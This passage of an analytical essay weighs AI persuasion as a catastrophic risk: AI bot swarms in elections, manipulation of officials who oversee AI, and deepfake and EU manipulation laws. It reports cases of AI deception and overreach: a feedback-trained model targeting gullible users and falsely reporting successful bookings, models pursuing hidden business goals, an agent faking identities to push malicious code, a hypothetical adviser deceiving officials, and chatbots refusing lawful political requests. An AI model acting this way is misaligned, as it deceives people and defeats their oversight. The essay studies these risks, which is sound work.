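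Someone who believed the claim for this reason needn't be gullible. She would have been mistaken about who was speaking, and the operator would have worked hard to cause that mistake. People can object to what the operator did without evaluating the claim. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination and false identities partly so that nobody has to act as a central judge of truth. They admit that detection is difficult, because genuine grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

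In Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed questions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions sooner and by more, and gained confidence faster, when all three agents disagreed with them from the start than when only one did. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as which policy to prefer. Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected coordination, and became more attached to their original view. A competent designer of an AI swarm would try to avoid such clues.

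In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time and a score for how closely the two descriptions matched. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, its members agreed less than those in groups made up only of people. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the group adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups led by people saw things like a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares. People at first resisted descriptions from partners they took to be AI, then gradually gave in as those descriptions became normal.

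The result may not carry over to politics, because players in this game aim to match their partners, whereas voters have reasons to stick to their opinions. It does suggest that small communities are more exposed than whole countries. An operator could never supply three quarters of a nation's political conversation, but 30 fake members would be enough in a neighbourhood group of 40.

### What researchers have observed

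Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist and co-author of the Science paper, writes in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) that the threat is "no longer theoretical". UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), which quotes his co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown, describes full-scale swarms as still theoretical. Both can be right, because people already run coordinated networks of AI personas, but none of the cases cited clearly has all the features in the definition.

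In 2023, Menczer and his colleagues found more than a thousand bots on Twitter promoting cryptocurrency scams. The bots held realistic conversations with each other and with people, which led the site's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely. The researchers identified the bots because their operators had not deleted posts in which ChatGPT refused a request. More careful operators would have escaped notice, so the known cases probably understate the problem, though nobody can measure by how much. Menczer also found that infiltrating a community is the most effective tactic, but that result comes from a simulation.

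According to Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, the US Department of Justice announced in July 2024 that it had disrupted a Russia-linked network of 968 accounts that used AI to impersonate Americans. They also cite signs of a growing industry, including a company that advertises software for running thousands of social media accounts at once. The advertising suggests that the company expects customers, but it does not show that the software changes people's minds.

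Evidence of persuasion is scarce. During the 2016 operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency, just 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its posts there, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Reason's *U.S. Voters Are 'Vulnerable' to 'Foreign Manipulation,' No Matter How Inept* (2022) mocks the New York Times for treating a later Russian account as a sign of voters' vulnerability when most of its posts drew little response. Schroeder and colleagues answer that AI agents could work more cheaply and learn more quickly than human operators. That is a fair point, but people would still have to read the posts to be persuaded by them.

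Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied about 274,000 posts on six races in the 2026 American midterms. It estimated that one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. In Georgia, bots wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by two candidates for governor. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, and Cyabra found no evidence that the fake accounts had changed votes. People ran some of the fake accounts, which fits the judgement in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) that campaigns combining humans and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones.

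One Russian campaign used more than 50 accounts, many posing as Israeli women, to try to fake a decline in support for Israel within both American parties, as LB.ua's *Росія активізувала кампанії дезінформації перед проміжними виборами у США* (2026) reports. The accounts posted in synchronised waves, but individual posts drew few views. Large view counts can also be misleading. UA.News' *Дослідники виявили накрутку переглядів фейків про демократів у США* describes a fake video about Senator Amy Klobuchar that has 155,300 views but two likes and no reposts, and researchers suspect that bots inflated the view count.

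Careful citizens may also check claims against unreliable sources. A polling firm confessed in August 2026 to faking survey results in two prominent races, as Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America*. In October, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who doubted the video and asked one of these tools about it could have been misled despite being careful.

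### Losing trust in institutions

Simon thinks a gradual loss of trust could do more harm than changed votes. He is mainly concerned with how governments, politicians, platforms and news organisations use AI in their ordinary work. Suppose a tax office lets an unreliable chatbot answer appeals, and the local newspaper replaces its reporters with generated summaries. Citizens who then trust both less are judging well. Simon worries that such careless uses, even when well meant, could damage democracy more than systems built to swing elections.

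Sensible caution can also have bad results when everyone practises it. Leyton-Brown expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less, which could help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to spread. For example, a nurse with 40 followers might post a true account of dangerous conditions at her hospital. Readers who know about AI personas have good reason to ignore her, but if they all do, the conditions continue.

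Propagandists might gain something even when nobody believes them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some would welcome being exposed, because discovering fake accounts makes people doubt real ones. Russian operations in the 2026 campaign aimed partly to erode confidence in democracy, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

Critics can answer that trust is worth having only when institutions deserve it. If the tax office's chatbot is bad, people should trust the office less until it improves. Some of the change may be healthy, since Schroeder and colleagues also see signs that people are turning to news outlets they can hold accountable. Simon's argument is also a problem for those who give the warnings, because much of the harm he describes involves no persuasion and so is a poor reason to class persuasion as a catastrophic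 risk.

### How severe the harm could be

The most extreme outcome that Schroeder and colleagues describe is "emergency" rule. Swarms would spread small doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public was willing to let a leader postpone an election or reject its result. That could well be a catastrophe. For this to happen, though, the swarms would have to reach a large audience, which the operations observed so far have struggled to do. The doubts would also have to last, and a leader would have to exploit them without the courts or his own officials stopping him. Swarms might make this easier for a leader, but nobody has measured by how much.

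A one-sided debate about tax would normally be much less serious, because voters can reverse a tax cut once they have heard the other side. McKenna's worry therefore fits the European list of systemic risks better than it fits OpenAI's criteria. A one-sided debate about how to regulate the AI companies themselves would be more serious. The companies might all favour the same answer, and competition between them would then do little to supply the arguments against it. The public would need those arguments to decide whether to limit the companies' power.

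## Manipulating overseers and officials rather than the public

AI swarms have struggled to reach large audiences, but some decisions are made by only a few people. Suppose a five-member board has to decide whether a company may connect a new AI system to the controls of a power grid. Two members are in favour, so persuading one more would win approval. In the earlier election example, a campaign had to win over 5,000 voters to close a gap of one percentage point.

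The board members are overseers, the people responsible for checking, approving or correcting what an AI system does. Trying to mislead one of them is targeted manipulation, which is aimed at a few chosen people whose decisions matter greatly. The table compares it with mass persuasion, the attempt to shift the opinions or votes of a large population.

| | Mass persuasion | Targeted manipulation |
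|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | Thousands or millions | One or a few |
| Effect needed | A small average shift in one direction | A change in one person's decision |
| Length of contact | Usually minutes | Possibly months of daily work |
| Who bears the harm | The whole population, including the people persuaded | Mostly people who had no part in the decision |
| Did the target accept scrutiny as part of a job? | No | Usually |
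| Does guarding against it restrict public speech? | Yes, if it limits what people may say or hear | No, if it only adds checks on official decisions |

The evidence that voters are hard to persuade has little bearing on the board, because its members can't use a party label to judge whether a control system is safe. A member may have no opinion until an adviser gives her one. But the chatbot trials don't show that she would be easy to mislead. A nine-point shift on a rating scale might not change her vote, and she can consult colleagues and read records before making a decision she will have to defend.

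### Advice that officials have good reason to trust

In the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing (2026) imagines a busy politician with a very capable AI adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spent hours helping to limit the political damage. Later, the AI tells him that one of his longtime human advisers is secretly undermining him. The claim is false, but the AI delivers it in the same helpful tone as its true advice. Several other sources seem to confirm it, though they all trace back in some way to the AI.

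In Rushing's view, AI would persuade people through the trust they already place in it, and they are wrong to picture a salesman trying to talk them into something. A politician, for example, trusts an AI because doing so has served him well. Checking everything it tells him would take up most of the time it saves, and rivals who checked less would get ahead. When the AI tells him something false, he accepts it for the same reason he accepted its true claims. Rushing thinks such an AI could convince people of things somewhat outside what they would normally believe, but not that 1+1=3.

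The same reasoning applies to Barnes's assistant, which is reliable wherever its user can check it. A good record is little help in detecting a single lie. Suppose an official can eventually check 1,000 of her adviser's claims from the past year, and 980 turn out to be correct. She could sensibly give the next claim about a 98% chance of being correct. If one of those 980 had been a deliberate lie, the record would show 979 correct claims, and she would have no reason to notice the difference.

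An official who relies on such an adviser isn't gullible, but she can still rely on it too much. Suppose an independent check costs £10,000 and the adviser has a 2% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would cost £50,000, the expected loss is £1,000, so the check isn't worth the money. If a mistake would cost £50 million, the expected loss is £1 million, and she should pay for the check. The adviser's good record on routine matters therefore doesn't justify approving the grid connection on its word alone. Rushing's example is harder, because the politician may see a warning about one of his staff as an ordinary personnel matter and not realise how much depends on it.

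*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, also argues that a few well-placed targets would be enough, but it relies much more on human weakness. It suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easier to manipulate than most people, because they expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. As evidence that AI can already manipulate people, it points to users who have developed delusions while talking to chatbots. It accepts that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, which makes them weak evidence about company executives. One commenter doubts that AI will soon surpass people at persuasion, because human minds evolved to be good at it, unlike mathematics.

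The paternalism critique is stronger against this second argument, which does rely on the targets of persuasion judging badly. Even so, saying that a few powerful people are biased towards their own products is very different from saying that ordinary citizens can't assess arguments.

### How an adviser could come to mislead people

Rushing assumes that the AI is trying hard to convince officials of particular falsehoods. This could happen because a foreign state has tampered with its training, or because the AI is misaligned (it pursues goals its developers did not intend) and seeks power. The post does not argue that either is likely.

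In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give some evidence that training can produce manipulation by accident. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model, and rate its answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the model to produce more of the answers that got good ratings, and repeated the process several times.

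In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as their therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, and their descriptions portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage these users while still giving everybody else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that it targeted these users even when it wasn't told they were gullible.

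Another of their settings puts the user in a position closer to an overseer's. The chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to tell some of them that the booking had succeeded. Even a user with good judgement could believe this, because users had only a limited view of what the chatbot had done. An official who reads an AI system's account of its own work is often in the same position.

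When the therapy chatbot wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this justification is a very clear example of what opponents of paternalism object to.

The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of its users. A random sample of 50 conversations would also have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of those users. An auditor worried about one official among a million users would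 need to examine that official's conversations.

All these users were simulated, and none was an official. But OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days.

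The GPT-4o episode is relevant to overseers because the people responsible for the release gave more weight to favourable ratings than to a warning from their own experts. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people or misled OpenAI's staff.

A company can also cause such behaviour by asking for it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models instructions from an imaginary business to steer its customers towards one of two options, always the one that the model did not recommend without the instruction. For example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher when instructed to steer her towards it.

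Fourteen of the models pushed the business's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, pushing the option in no more than 2.1% of its replies. The models also targeted well-informed customers. In the nine freely available models, the hidden goal increased the use of customers' stated knowledge to persuade them by 3.4 percentage points more than it increased the use of their admitted ignorance. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so we can't tell how often real customers would have given in.

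*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the choices of 233 participants. In scenarios about emotional problems, such as how to resolve a conflict, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an AI adviser with a hidden goal, compared with 12.8% for an adviser that was only trying to help. Yet 86.4% rated the manipulative adviser as helpful, nearly as many as the 87.1% who said so of the honest one. Finding an adviser helpful may therefore be poor evidence that it is honest.

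These participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and Akbulut and colleagues did not test officials either. An official has more at stake and more people to consult, but she may also be busier and have used the adviser for much longer.

### Whether anybody would catch the lie

The argument also assumes that independent checks are weak. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally provided some evidence about this after setting seven models a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, which is software that outsiders can help to write. The agent created fake identities to pressure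 one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood its actions were affecting the real world, and found no evidence that they caused harm. The institute declined Scientific American's interview requests, so the details come mainly from its own account. It says it plans to have METR, which evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

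Proponents of the critique can fairly cite the maintainer as an example of epistemic vigilance under pressure. But the maintainer had an easier task than Rushing's politician, because maintainers expect to examine strangers' code and the agent had no record of giving good advice. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

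Rushing points out that an AI would need to succeed only occasionally, while people might have to be vigilant all the time. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of harmful proposals. Over 100 such proposals, the chance that at least one gets past her is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a second, equally careful reviewer also has to approve each proposal, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance of missing any one harmful proposal falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of missing at least one of 100 falls from 63% to about 1%. A real reviewer working alone would probably do better than 63%, because catching one harmful proposal would make her more suspicious of the next. But if both reviewers read the same AI summary, their mistakes would no longer be independent, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the other.

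Official checks can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A commenter on Rushing's post mentions a British police force that banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match and cited evidence that included an earlier team visit made up by AI. Somebody should have checked whether the visit took place. The mistake came to light, and the chief of the force apologised.

Rushing's remaining assumption is that other AI systems won't expose the lie, either because they cooperate with the first system or because they never see the relevant evidence. The AISI incident is weak evidence that such cooperation is possible. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used some of what it had left behind. But these agents were all trying to solve the same problem, so the incident doesn't show that systems from competing companies,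 with different tasks, would help one another deceive an official.

Even if a second AI contradicted the first, Rushing thinks an official might not know which to believe, or might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. The official might also become more suspicious of AI in general, but Rushing expects suspicious people to lose out to those who trust AI and therefore work faster. This is plausible for two companies racing to release a product, but less convincing for the board that regulates the power grid, because the board has no competitor and can usually wait for a second opinion. Governments competing for military advantage might feel as much pressure as the companies.

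Another commenter objects that governments already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. These advisers have some influence, but they haven't destroyed democracy. The commenter expects AI advisers to be much the same, unless decision-makers can no longer follow the issues and have to defer to the AI advisers on almost everything. Rushing replies that human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advised still decided mostly for themselves whether to believe them. An AI might advise a whole government and also summarise the documents its officials would use to check the advice.

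Rushing's reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on arrangements that a government can change. If officials still read some original documents and hear from people who don't use the same AI, the AI's position is closer to that of an influential human adviser. The post describes what would happen without precautions if AI systems outperformed people at every job that can be done remotely and made AI research a hundred times faster. It therefore gives a stronger reason to keep independent sources of advice than to predict that officials will be helpless.

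The commenter also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could persuade people to do that human advisers could not. Rushing had no particular decision in mind but suggested that many smaller ones might add up to a catastrophe, and did not rule out a few very important ones. The board's decision about the power grid could be one of the very important ones if the system it approved could cause a long blackout.

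By the end of the exchange, the commenter agreed that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to AI systems as capable as those Rushing describes, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem. Proponents of the critique could use this distinction to accept that excessive reliance on AI advisers might be catastrophic while denying that persuading the public belongs in the same category. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction in its second list. Under the broad definition of persuasion, though, a false claim from a trusted adviser still counts, whether the official believes it because of the adviser's eloquence or its record.

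### Whether officials can complain of paternalism

Most of the critique's premises don't fit the trusted-adviser argument. That argument does not assume that people judge badly, so premise 1 is wrong about it. Even if premise 2 is true, officials could still be manipulated, because relying on a source that has usually been right is part of judging well.

Premise 3 is also hard to apply. Suppose the law requires two board members to examine the evidence separately before the board approves a connection to the grid. The members accepted the rule when they took the job, and its purpose is to protect everyone who uses electricity, so it isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's account. It doesn't seem to violate Shiffrin's principle either, because whether the grid is safe was never a matter for one member to decide as she liked. Banks often require two signatures on a large payment, and few managers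 take this as a judgment that they are incompetent.

An audit that compares a decision with the evidence for it is just as easy to defend. The auditor can ask a member which documents she read and whether anyone confirmed the adviser's main claims. The member owes people this explanation because she decides on their behalf. In her private life, she can still read whatever she likes and talk to any chatbot. Neither the audit nor the second approval stops a citizen from publishing or hearing anything, so premise 4 doesn't apply to either measure.

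Officials could still object legitimately to how such checks are used. If a minister demanded a second approval only for the decisions of a regulator who had ruled against him, she would have good reason to think he wanted to overrule her. Members of parliament are a harder case, because part of their job is to listen to arguments from anyone. A rule about which AI advisers they may consult could let a government decide what the opposition hears. It would be safer to require them to disclose how they used AI in their official work, or to give them independent human researchers.

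The argument for auditing board members doesn't justify auditing voters, even though voters could be said to hold a kind of office, since their decisions also affect other people. Voters haven't agreed to explain their decisions to anyone, and the secret ballot exists partly to protect them from having to. A board member's duty to justify her decisions comes from a job that she can refuse or resign, whereas citizens shouldn't have to give up their vote to avoid inspection.

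The critic's best answer is that people use the danger to officials to justify measures aimed at the public. Several of the proposals in Rushing's post, for example, concern AI systems or the government's use of them, such as making it harder for copies of the same AI to coordinate across government. But the post also suggests that social media companies could make their platforms mostly or entirely human. This would affect millions of people who have no official role, including anyone who wanted to read an AI system's arguments there.

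There is some reason to connect manipulating officials with manipulating the public, because officials learn what the public thinks partly from social media and letters. A politician who mistakes a thousand AI-written messages for a thousand worried constituents is misinformed about the people he represents. But his office could check whether the messages came from real constituents without limiting what anyone may post.

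The EU Code makes it easy to confuse the two problems because its definition of harmful manipulation covers both. Evidence about a few officials could therefore help keep manipulation on the list of risks and then support precautions that affect everyone. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, so "too often" is the critic's impression. But the objection is right that anyone who wants to keep AI-written arguments off social media has to show how those arguments affect their readers, and can't rely on a board member's duty to accept a second opinion.

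## How warnings can become restrictions on speech

Proponents of the paternalism critique expect warnings about persuasion to lead to limits on what the public may say and hear. Premise 4 is worded as a claim about what the warnings license, but it is also a prediction. Regulators would respond to the warnings by adding persuasion to an official list of risks, and legislators would then require companies to prevent it. To avoid penalties, the companies would block more than the law requires, and people would lose access to lawful arguments.

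Each step needs its own evidence, because a series of fairly likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Nobody knows the real chances, but if each of the four steps after the warning had an even chance of following from the one before, only one warning in 16 would end with the loss of lawful arguments. Even the first step isn't automatic, since OpenAI took persuasion off its list of risks, although the European Union has put harmful manipulation on its own.

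JD Vance, the American vice-president, came close to stating the critique in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said that protecting a child from a predator online was quite different from keeping an adult from "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation", and that Americans could be trusted to think and debate for themselves. He was criticizing government control of misinformation in general, not warnings about persuasive chatbots. His government has since tried to influence what AI says. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral.

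### The right to hear an argument

American law supports the critique unusually strongly because it protects listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The post office had held back a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, and the Court ruled that he shouldn't have had to ask officials for his own mail.

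The Court based its decision on Lamont's rights, not those of a magazine in Beijing, so the case supports the voter's complaint about a ban on chatbots. The law in *Lamont* was also fairly mild, since anybody could get the communist propaganda by requesting it. But in 1965 many people would have hesitated to tell the government they wanted to read it. A rule that made adults register with the state before discussing politics with a chatbot could discourage them in the same way.

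In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), consumers challenged a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Virginia feared that customers would choose the cheapest pharmacist and drive careful pharmacists out of business. The Supreme Court rejected this "highly paternalistic approach" and preferred to let well-informed people judge their own interests. It added that states could still forbid false or misleading advertisements. The decision therefore helps a company only if its chatbot gives true prices.

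Political lies have more protection than commercial ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, although the man who challenged it had lied deliberately. To punish a political falsehood, an American government usually has to show some further harm, and even then a court will ask whether the government could have prevented that harm without restricting speech.

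### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two laws against election deepfakes that September. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say they sued within minutes (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024).

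One law, AB 2839, covered people who distributed realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election, or to undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received one could sue, and parodists were exempt only if they added a notice that the material was manipulated. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such material within 72 hours during the months around an election, according to law professor Russell Weaver's brief for the challengers (*Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

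Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted much of the warning behind AB 2839, the state's law on election deepfakes. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he found that deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in protecting them. He mentioned automated calls in New Hampshire that used a voice like President Biden's to tell people not to vote. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he held that California's did not. The state already had defamation laws, and it could have relied on fact-checking or restricted only lies about when and where to vote.

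The law was also one-sided, because it punished a fake that made a candidate look bad but not one that showed her rescuing a child from a river. Mendez thought it was too vague as well, because nobody could tell in advance which fakes would hurt a candidate. For example, a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders might delight her supporters and repel everyone else. When he asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. The case fits McKenna's prediction that people would fight over the conditions for acceptable persuasion.

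Mendez thought the compulsory notice didn't solve the problem, because on many videos it would have filled the screen and ruined the joke. He ended by quoting a line from an older Supreme Court opinion, "every person must be his own watchman for truth". His order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people who sued, but not against anyone else.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Colorado Politics (2025) reported that he gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments against it. California's appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). Critics who cite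 both laws as proven censorship therefore have a constitutional ruling on only one of them. If California wins its appeal, courts may still have to decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment.

A federal judge in Hawaii has blocked a similar state law. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* quotes one of that law's defenders, the political scientist Danny de Gracia, who wrote that America's founders wanted "an enlightened citizenry, not an impassioned mob". He thought labels would hardly inconvenience a satirical website. Premise 1 of the critique fits de Gracia much better than Barnes, because de Gracia does seem to worry about how the public will react.

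These laws are good evidence that a warning can quickly lead to a rule that covers lawful satire. Newsom signed them less than eight weeks after Kohls posted his video. They are also evidence that courts can stop the process, since Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 about two weeks after that. But the warnings behind the laws were about faked recordings in elections, and none of the laws rested on a finding that persuasion is a catastrophic risk. They show that a narrower warning about deception led to restrictions, and only suggest what a broader warning might do.

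### Minnesota's unresolved case

Minnesota's law has survived so far. Since 2023 the state has made it a crime to share a realistic fake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election, intending to harm a candidate or influence the result. Candidates who break the law can lose their nomination or office. Kohls challenged the law with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video.

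In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. Franson had voted for the law, then waited more than sixteen months before asking a court to block it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) also held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because his labelled parodies weren't deepfakes under the law. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the law's only test is how realistic a video is, with no exception for labels. The Institute may be wrong, but anyone who posts a joke would have to risk its being right.

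The court declined to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), and the lower court is holding it for possible coordination with a suit by Musk's company X Corp. Bloomberg Law reported that X lost its Section 230 argument for lack of standing because it produced no evidence that it faced enforcement. Minnesotans are therefore approaching the November 2026 elections without a ruling on whether the law violates their freedom of speech.

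One of the state's experts argued that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes, and cited an article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded his testimony. His mistake shows that an expert on deception can be as careless as anybody else, though not that he was wrong about deepfakes. It was also discovered in a court case, where opponents had a strong reason to check his sources. Most voters have no such reason to check a social media post.

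### A public debate about deepfakes

People can take deception seriously and still oppose a ban. At an Open to Debate event in Arizona, four speakers, two on each side, debated whether the law should treat political deepfakes as protected speech. Nina Jankowicz, who in 2022 briefly led a US government board on disinformation that critics compared to a ministry of truth, argued for protection. She said that "we don't need to ban them to inform voters" and that a ban would put free expression at too much risk.

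Her partner, Robert Corn-Revere, said that a political message should not receive less protection because it is delivered with advanced technology. He is chief counsel of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which has also filed a brief against AB 2655. On the other side, Ryan Calo said that AI makes it possible "to subvert reality at the touch of a button". Susan Benesch argued that protecting deepfakes automatically would distort the rights that the First Amendment exists to defend.

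Benesch's and Corn-Revere's positions are closer than they sound. Benesch objected to automatic protection, so she could still want courts to protect many deepfakes. Corn-Revere's point about technology is convincing when viewers can recognise the fake as comment, as they would with a cartoon of a senator taking a bribe. It is weaker when the fake works by making people believe they are watching a real event, because a faked recording of the bribe is manufactured evidence rather than an expression of opinion.

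The moderator said that President Trump saw a fake video of an American aircraft carrier on fire during the Iran war and phoned a general, who could tell him what had happened. Most people can't do that, so they depend on journalists and officials to correct such a video, and on hearing the correction in time.

A ban on deepfakes can also miss the most misleading part of a message. In North Carolina, a state senator's campaign released an advertisement showing a cartoonish AI version of his opponent, a yoga teacher, tangled up in her own limbs, with a notice that the clips were AI-generated. In WHQR's *Slopping Towards Bethlehem*, the reporter admits that he first thought the advertisement should surely be illegal, then wonders whether he was only reacting emotionally. When he checked it, the part that looked probably false was an ordinary spoken claim about a group that supposedly supported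 her. The campaign's evidence was a screenshot of a search result. A rule against realistic fakes would not have covered that claim.

### Why companies might remove too much

Weaver points out that under AB 2655 a platform would face no penalty for removing a lawful post, but could face penalties and a court order for keeping an illegal one. This gives platforms a reason to remove more than the law requires. Suppose a post earns a platform $1, and keeping it would cost $10,000 in penalties and legal fees if it turned out to be illegal. Removing the post is then cheaper whenever the chance that it is illegal is greater than 1 in 10,000. A platform that followed this rule could delete thousands of lawful posts for every illegal one.

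Weaver cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), an older case in which officials put similar pressure on booksellers. A Rhode Island commission told distributors that certain books were unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped circulating the listed books, even though no court had found them illegal, so adults lost access to them too. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The case supports the critic's fear because the commission restricted the books without having to ban them.

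There is less evidence that the deepfake laws have had this effect. California agreed not to enforce AB 2655, so nobody could observe how platforms would behave under it. In the Minnesota case, Kohls claimed that the law would discourage people from sharing his work, but Colloton noted that he offered no evidence of this and that people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times. Some of them might also have reposted his other videos if the law hadn't existed, but that is hard to measure. X and the video platform Rumble went to court instead of removing everything, though a small forum probably couldn't afford to.

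Chatbots refuse some lawful political requests. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* describes a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models for political content such as critical pamphlets, rude limericks and reasons to join a protest, as if the user were in Australia. Anthropic's Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused to do so against China's leader or the king of Thailand. Overall, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that don't, according to LiFO's *Νέα μελέτη δείχνει ότι τα μεγάλα AI μοντέλα δυσκολεύονται να κριτικάρουν αυταρχικές*, a Greek report on the study.

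An Australian who wants to criticise the Thai monarchy therefore gets less help making a lawful argument. But the Board couldn't determine why the models refused. Companies may have feared legal trouble, or the models may have learned to be cautious from text that censorship had shaped. If training data is the cause, repealing every law against AI manipulation wouldn't end the refusals.

### The European ban, element by element

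Europe has gone further than listing manipulation as a risk. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some of it since February 2025, and the ban covers simple AI systems as well as the most advanced. A regulator has to establish all of the following:

1. Someone has placed an AI system on the European market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
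3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People consequently make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

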